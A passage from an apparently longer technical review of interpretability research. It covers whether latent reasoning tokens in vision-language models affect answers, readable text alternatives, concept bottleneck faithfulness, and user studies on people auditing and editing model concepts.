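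*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) extended the replacement test to four designs: Monet, LVR, ILVR and LanteRn. The researchers replaced each model's latent tokens with tokens from an unrelated image, random noise or zeros, or removed them entirely. For every model and benchmark, at least one of these changes left accuracy roughly the same. The researchers counted a model as relying on its latent tokens only if it did significantly better with them than under every one of these changes, and none of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark met that standard. The standard is strict, and two of the three benchmarks have fewer than 300 questions, but the third has 3,000 and gave the same result.

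Their results also show why the choice of replacement matters. With latent tokens from an unrelated image, one version of Monet scored 69.8 percent on GQA, close to its original 70 percent. Accuracy fell to between 33 and 42 percent when the tokens were replaced with noise or zeros, or removed. Those drops came from the unfamiliar input and not from lost information, but testing only those three conditions would have made the latent tokens seem essential.

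Supplying the correct targets hardly helped either, so the poor quality of the latent tokens doesn't seem to be the explanation. On data similar to the models' training data, it changed accuracy by between 0 and 4 points. Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the training data were at fault, because the helper images were mostly crops of an image the model already had. When they retrained LanteRn with blank placeholders instead of latent tokens, it reached 79 percent, the same as with the correct targets.

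They then made the latent tokens necessary. In one experiment, they hid the relevant region of each training image, so that only the latent tokens carried its information. The retrained model scored 75 percent with correct targets and about 60 percent with any of the replacements. In another experiment, the model had to infer the rotation between two Tetris-like shapes and apply it to a third.

| Latent tokens supplied | Accuracy on rotations |
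|---|---|
| Correct targets | 86 |
| The model's own | 33 |
| From an unrelated helper image | 30 |
| Zeros | 25 |
| Blank placeholders, trained without helper images | 34 |

Guessing would score 25 percent. The model can use latent tokens, but it can't produce useful ones. The tokens it produced were almost identical across problems, with an average similarity of 0.98, and did no better than blank placeholders. The score with correct targets is high partly because the helper image appears to show the third shape already rotated, which nearly gives away the answer. A model will probably learn to use a readable step only if the step carries information that the model can't easily get elsewhere.

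### The same step in words

Li and colleagues also built CapImagine, an alternative to latent tokens. They took Monet's training examples and had a small vision-language model describe each helper image in words, such as what a crop shows or which number a marking highlights. They discarded ambiguous and inconsistent examples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 17,000 of about 125,000. CapImagine writes such descriptions as it reasons and receives no extra images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

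| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 68.0 | 63.8 | 45.8 |
| Monet | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| Monet, same 17,000 examples | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | – |
| CapImagine, placeholder for descriptions | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| CapImagine | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 54.8 |

CapImagine, whose intermediate step is readable, beats Monet, whose step is not, on all four benchmarks, and it also beats Monet when both train on the same examples. Making the step readable therefore doesn't reduce accuracy here and seems to improve it. CapImagine also generates answers about as fast as Monet.

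The fourth row shows that the descriptions account for only a small part of the improvement over Qwen2.5-VL. The model in that row used the same filtered examples, but with a single placeholder in place of each description. It achieved about two thirds of the gain on V* and nearly all of it on the other three benchmarks. The descriptions mattered more for puzzles, adding 5.4 points on assembling jigsaws and 6.7 on comparing views of a scene.

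Li and colleagues also tested whether CapImagine's answers depend on the reasoning it writes. They had it answer each question, removed the answer, and had another language model rewrite the reasoning to lead to a wrong conclusion. CapImagine then completed the altered text. Accuracy fell from 85.9 to 22.5 percent on V* and from 74.1 to 24.0 percent on HR-Bench 4K. They contrast this with the tiny effects of replacing latent tokens, and conclude that text plays a much stronger causal role than latent tokens do.

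That conclusion is probably right, though the two tests aren't equivalent. Replacing latent tokens with a constant removes information, while rewriting the text adds support for a wrong answer. Swapping in a description from an unrelated image would be a closer match to the latent-token test. The placeholder model's results suggest that CapImagine would lose only a modest amount of accuracy without its descriptions, so, like the drawings in 3D scenes, they influence the answer far more than they improve it.

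An auditor who reads a description saying the apple is green can predict that CapImagine will answer "green". But a drop of more than 60 points also means that the model rarely checked the text against the image, so a single false sentence may be enough to cause a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues found that DeepEyes, which receives real crops, was still slightly more accurate than CapImagine on V* and HR-Bench, and they suggest that looking at the image again has benefits that text can't provide. The crop replacements by Liu and colleagues make this doubtful. If replacing DeepEyes's crops with irrelevant ones lowers its accuracy by about a point, its 4-point lead on V* probably comes mostly from its training.

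### Concept scores and an independent reader

For a concept bottleneck model, there is no doubt that the concept scores drive the answer. What needs testing is whether the scores mean what their names say. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that add a concept layer to an image network whose weights stay frozen. They call the concept layer π faithful if it minimizes

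E[ℓ(π(f(x)), c)]

where f(x) is the frozen network's vector for image x, c holds the true concepts, ℓ is the error, and the average covers the images on which people will use the model. This differs from faithfulness as a causal property. It is also a relative standard, since a layer can meet it and still be wrong often if the frozen network never encoded the concept.

The layer can fail to meet this standard if its designers trained it on concept photographs that look unlike the task's images, or on another model's labels that contain systematic errors. For example, if the labeling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the layer learns to score water under the name "boat". Random labeling errors do less damage because they tend to average out.

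To detect such failures, Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept scores but replaced the classifier that reads them. The usual classifier learns from the scores, so it can adapt to wrong ones. The replacement, which they call an oracle, applies the correct rule for deriving the answer from true concepts. They tested this on computer-generated images of single objects that differ in shape, color and texture, with 36 possible answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

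| How the concept layer learned | Concepts | Answer, learned classifier | Answer, oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25 percent random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP labels | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 labels | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. With the oracle, the model that learned from very different images gets four in five questions wrong, and the model that used Grounding DINO's labels is barely above chance. The Grounding DINO model follows the design of VLG-CBM, and the CLIP and DINOv3 models follow the design of Label-free CBM. Grounding DINO's poor result may be specific to these images, which show plain shapes on a white background.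 On photographs of birds, Debole and colleagues found its labels far more accurate than CLIP's.

Concept accuracy and the oracle test also rank the models differently. Grounding DINO's concepts were right 85 percent of the time, much more often than DINOv3's, but the oracle did far worse with Grounding DINO's concepts. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, which lowers plain accuracy only slightly. An auditor who has true labels for a few hundred images should therefore run both tests.

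Without such labels, she can at least check how much the concept photographs differ from the task images. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The concept layer made more errors on the task when the classifier could separate them more easily, with a correlation above 0.9 across the four image sets compared.

Schmalwasser and colleagues' measure for patterned labeling errors is less convincing. It is the correlation between a labeler's errors and the activity of the frozen network, and it requires true concept labels. Grounding DINO scored best of the three labelers, at 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and they call it the preferred choice under this criterion. Yet the oracle almost always failed with the concept layer that Grounding DINO produced.

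## Experiments with people who use concepts to check a model

Even when a model's answer depends on its concepts, an auditor has to notice that a concept is wrong, know its correct value and decide whether to believe the model's new answer. Most researchers who study correction skip these steps and, like Koh and colleagues, have a program replace the predicted concepts with their true values.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tested a concept model for cancer scans by replacing every wrong concept prediction and leaving the right ones alone. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper states that this test assumes someone already knows which predictions are wrong, and it leaves tests with radiologists to future work. Real auditors miss errors, change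 correct values and sometimes reject a correct answer.

### Sorting emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues had 363 people sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 others sort photographs of birds into two species of sparrow. Each task had its own concept bottleneck model, with six concepts and a linear final layer. The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", are partly a matter of opinion, while the bird concepts are visible features such as a striped chest. Two of the researchers labeled the test items by hand and agreed on 90 percent of the bird labels but only 74 percent of the email labels. The table shows participants' accuracy in percent.

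| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

The model was right on eight of each participant's ten items, so someone who accepted every label would have scored 80 percent. The groups with concepts scored only 2 or 3 points above that.

All three supported groups did significantly better than the unaided group on emails, but only the two groups with concepts did so on birds. The three supported groups didn't differ significantly from one another on either task, so these averages don't establish that concepts help more than the label alone.

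The results for emails that the model misclassified are stronger evidence that concepts help. Participants who saw the concepts judged 68 percent of these emails correctly, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the label. The difference remained significant after correction for twelve comparisons. However, the misclassified emails came from a pool of only six, and Bogani and colleagues report no such advantage for the group that could also edit the concepts.

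The instructions may explain part of the difference. Those for the concept groups, unlike those for the label-only group, explained what each feature meant and whether it pointed to a fraudulent or a legitimate email. A group that received the list of features without the model's readings would show how much the readings contribute.

On birds, the concepts seem to have helped people accept right labels but not reject wrong ones. When the model was right, people's accuracy was 74 percent without support, 85 with the label, 90 with concepts and 89 with editable concepts. When it was wrong, the overall averages imply that their accuracy was about 69 percent without support, 55 with the label and 50 with concepts, each give or take about 5 points because of rounding. Participants who could edit the concepts scored 60 percent. None of the differences on misclassified birds was significant, but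 the pattern suggests that wrong labels misled some people who would otherwise have been right, and that seeing the concepts didn't prevent this.

### Who edits, and what editing adds

Participants who could edit changed 33 percent of the wrong bird concepts and 5 percent of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. People therefore tended to edit the right concepts, but these rates would cause trouble in a larger model. With the 112 concepts of Koh and colleagues' bird models, three or four of them wrong, a person editing at the bird rates would fix about one wrong concept and change about five right ones. (Some changes to right values were probably experiments, since the instructions invited participants to explore how the label would respond.)

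Participants classified 88 percent of birds correctly when they edited at least one concept and 79 percent when they edited none. Editing made no significant difference on emails.

About a third of the participants who could edit never did, 31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study. Without them, accuracy on birds rose from 83 to 86 percent, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79. Correctly classified birds added about 1.6 points to the overall figure and misclassified birds about 1, although Bogani and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the misclassified birds. Accuracy on those rose more, from 60 to 65 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent on the correctly classified birds, but there were four times as many correctly classified birds.

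The comparison also loses the benefit of random assignment, since people who choose to edit may be more careful in general, while the label-only group still includes its careless members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails. That is some evidence, though motivation could easily matter more with unfamiliar sparrows than with emails that most people can already judge. Requiring a random half of the participants to edit at least one concept per image would separate the effect of editing from that of self-selection.

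Another imbalance could have had the opposite effect, making the concepts look less useful than they are. In the bird study, the researchers excluded 196 people who failed an attention check: 130 from the unaided group, 38 from the label-only group and 28 from the two concept groups combined. If the excluded people were careless, those left in the unaided group were unusually careful. The researchers suggest instead that people in the unaided group overlooked the checks because they weren't used to reading text on the screen.

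Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a right answer. When the model classified a bird correctly, each additional concept error reduced the odds that participants would accept the label by 28% if they could see but not edit the concepts. Participants who could edit the concepts showed no such decline. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), neither group's trend was significant by itself, and no image had more than two concept errors.

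### Clinicians and blackjack players

The participants in the bird and email tasks had no special expertise. For *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, with help from a model that was right on 70 percent of them. The clinicians could adjust the model's 22 clinical concepts with sliders, and half of the clinicians also received saliency maps.

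Seven of the clinicians made 93 edits, on 32 of the 120 image readings. The edits left the concepts at least as accurate as before, but only 14 of them changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs concepts differently from people. Leakage could produce the same pattern, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. Clinicians who edited were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who didn't. Since everyone had the sliders, the study can't show what the concepts or the ability to edit them added.

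Furby and colleagues also measured trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model. Clinicians agreed with it 81.8 percent of the time on images they didn't edit, well above its accuracy of 70 percent, which the researchers interpret as over-trust. Clinicians agreed with its initial diagnosis 65.6 percent of the time on images they did edit. But they probably edited when they already doubted the diagnosis. If their doubts were justified, the model was right on more than 70 percent of the images they left alone, and agreeing with it there was reasonable. Agreement on the images the model got wrong would be a better measure of over-trust.

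The other experiment had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. The model predicted concepts, including the total value of the player's cards, and recommended a move. Half the players had a model that was 99 percent accurate, and half had one that was 81 percent accurate because its training cards used a different design for aces and sevens. The table shows the percentage of the time that players in the groups without saliency maps chose the best move.

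| Support | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Editable concepts, never edited | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Editable concepts, edited | 83.8 | 84.3 |

Seeing the concepts improved play (p = 0.042), but editing them didn't significantly improve it. These groups had only 13 players each, and the last two rows divide a group further by what its players chose to do. The tests were also one-tailed, so they looked for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value for seeing the concepts, to about 0.08, and the paper reports ten tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Bogani and colleagues add that sliders are a confusing way to edit yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card is worth 10.

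Furby and colleagues warn of over-trust here too, because players who edited agreed with the model more often, usually without playing better. Their averages give little support for this warning, since players agreed with the accurate model on 80 percent of moves and with the inaccurate one on 75 percent, in both cases less often than the model was right. The paper compares agreement with accuracies of 99.8 and 96.4 percent, but those are the models' accuracies on concepts. Players may still have followed the model on the moves it got wrong, which the averages can't show.

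### Removing a concept from the whole model

Correcting a model one image at a time does not fix a systematic fault. If a bird classifier relies on the background, an auditor would have to correct it again for every new photograph. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), six computer science graduate students instead reviewed each model's whole list of concepts and marked the irrelevant ones.

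One dataset, Waterbirds, combines birds with backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. The other, MetaShift, shows cats and dogs in similarly misleading surroundings. Enouen and Galhotra measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of animal and background that the model handles worst. They used two kinds of model: PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches that the students judged from examples, and Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are phrases. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

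| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Remove marked concepts | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Remove, then retrain as usual | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removing concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM much worse. PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts, so it could use others instead, while Post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30 and had relied heavily on the ones the students removed. Ordinary retraining often restored the same fault through different concepts. After the students' feedback removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest" from one Post-hoc CBM, the retrained model relied on "water" and "bamboo".

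CBDebug, the method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, uses the marked concepts to change the training data:

1. Record how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts.
2. Shuffle the class labels to make a second dataset in which background and class are unrelated, and train a classifier to tell its entries from the originals.
3. Give each image the weight u = η / (1 − η), where η is the classifier's estimated probability that the entry comes from the shuffled data. A waterbird on grass gets a high weight and a waterbird on a beach a low one.
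4. Mix pictures of the marked concepts into low-weight images, without changing their labels, and retrain.

Combining the students' judgments with a retraining method gave the highest worst-group accuracy of the four treatments in every column, although results for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The students' judgments were thus useful, but deleting a bad concept was not enough to produce this gain.

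The students had an easier job than a real auditor would. Their instructions explained shortcuts with the example of wolves in snow and told them that the phrase list included some likely shortcuts. Even so, pairs of students agreed on only 51 percent of the phrases for Waterbirds and 45 percent for MetaShift, compared with 98 and 82 percent for the image patches. The low agreement on phrases is surprising, since they are supposed to be more readable than patches. People may also not be needed to mark the phrases. When GPT-3.5 marked them instead, worst-group accuracy after CBDebug was 58.3 percent on Waterbirds and 87.5 percent on MetaShift, close to the results with students.

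### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often explanations that seem helpful lead people to correct or incorrect conclusions. They showed 32 graduate students and researchers photographs of manufactured products, each with an explanation and a model's verdict on whether the product was defective. Participants said whether the verdict looked correct and whether the explanation helped. The researchers called an explanation effective if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the verdict correctly, and misleading if the participant found it helpful but judged the verdict incorrectly. The table shows the results from 582 responses as percentages.

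| Model | Effective | Misleading | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD (concepts) | 73.5 | 3.1 | 23.5 |
| Anomaly-OV (generated text) | 60.7 | 11.7 | 27.6 |
| AnomalyGPT (generated text) | 33.2 | 18.4 | 48.4 |

These counts depend on how accurate each model was, because participants mostly saw different images for different models and each model kept its natural rate of errors. Suppose a model is right 96 percent of the time, and participants accept every verdict without checking it and call 76.6 percent of the explanations helpful. The model would score 73.5 percent effective and 3.1 percent misleading, exactly as CONVAD did. Results for wrong verdicts alone and a comparison group that got no explanation would be more informative. The displays also differed, since CONVAD and AnomalyGPT came with a heatmap of the suspected defect and Anomaly-OV didn't.

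Stropeni and colleagues also report that correcting concepts improved CONVAD's defect detection. That test used true concept values instead of the participants' corrections, and even then detection got worse for two product types, transistors and toothbrushes.

### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts partly because of an earlier experiment by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. The experiment recruited 125 participants online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Some participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present in a photograph of a scene. A display used their marks to compute a score for each of four possible classes, and they then guessed which class the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of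 concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Model's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the prediction was the class with the highest score given the concepts the participant marked as present. The researchers used only images where the true concepts lead to the model's answer, so perfect recognition would have given 100 percent accuracy. Participants misjudged which concepts were present, which lowered their accuracy by more than a third, and they did barely better than people who had only looked at examples.

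Participants saw how much of the model's behavior explanations of different lengths accounted for, then chose the length they preferred. Eighty-two percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32. They note that developers debugging a model might accept longer lists, although they don't expect expertise to change how well people recognize concepts. An auditor of a concept bottleneck model also starts with the model's own concept predictions, and checking those may be faster than marking every concept from scratch.

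The number of sparse features far exceeds this limit. The dictionary that Kulkarni and colleagues started from has 65,536 features, about 2,000 times as many as the longest list in the experiment. Only a few are active at once, but in the models that Kravets and colleagues trained, that still means roughly 70 features in each of an image's 256 tokens. At 46.2 seconds for 32 concepts, checking them all would take about seven hours per image. Neighboring tokens share features, so a list without repeats would be shorter, but even a single token has more than twice as many features as people were willing to read.

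An auditor can work through more concepts when reviewing a model once than when checking every answer. The students who debugged PIP-Net worked through lists of 100 to 200 concepts, far too many to check for each photograph.

### Audits of multimodal reasoning models

These experiments all used models that choose from a short list of answers. There is much less evidence on how people check models that answer open-ended questions or write out their reasoning. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), readers used a vision-language model that writes a reasoning trace and a draft report for CT scans. They gave an average rating of 4.75, between "agree" and "strongly agree", to the statements "includes correct statements about key observations" and "does not include speculative or unsupported statements". Reported time per scan fell from about 26 minutes to 13. Readers gave the model only 2.60 for finding something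 they had missed. The paper describes these results as preliminary perceptions that don't measure diagnostic accuracy. High ratings also can't show whether readers would notice a false trace.

In *RadPRISM* (2026), readers marked a chest x-ray model's labels for individual concepts as right or wrong. On one set of about 100 images, they judged 97 percent of the labels for central venous lines correct, but only 77 percent of those for feeding tubes and for the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. These results show which concepts are unreliable, but not whether checking them helps anyone catch a wrong diagnosis.

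There appear to be no published experiments in which people predict a multimodal reasoning model's answer from its caption, scene graph or sparse features. There also appear to be none that measure how often people catch the model's wrong answers with and without the readable step, or whether its answers improve when people rewrite a caption or fix a relation in a graph.

Results from classifiers may not carry over to these tasks. A caption has no fixed list of items to check, so an auditor has to notice what is missing as well as what is false. A fluent but false description could also persuade an auditor to accept an answer she would have questioned without it. The most direct way to test whether a bottleneck makes auditing easier would be to give similar auditors the same questions and have some check a model with a built-in bottleneck while others check an end-to-end model using probes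 or a sparse autoencoder. Nobody seems to have run that comparison either.
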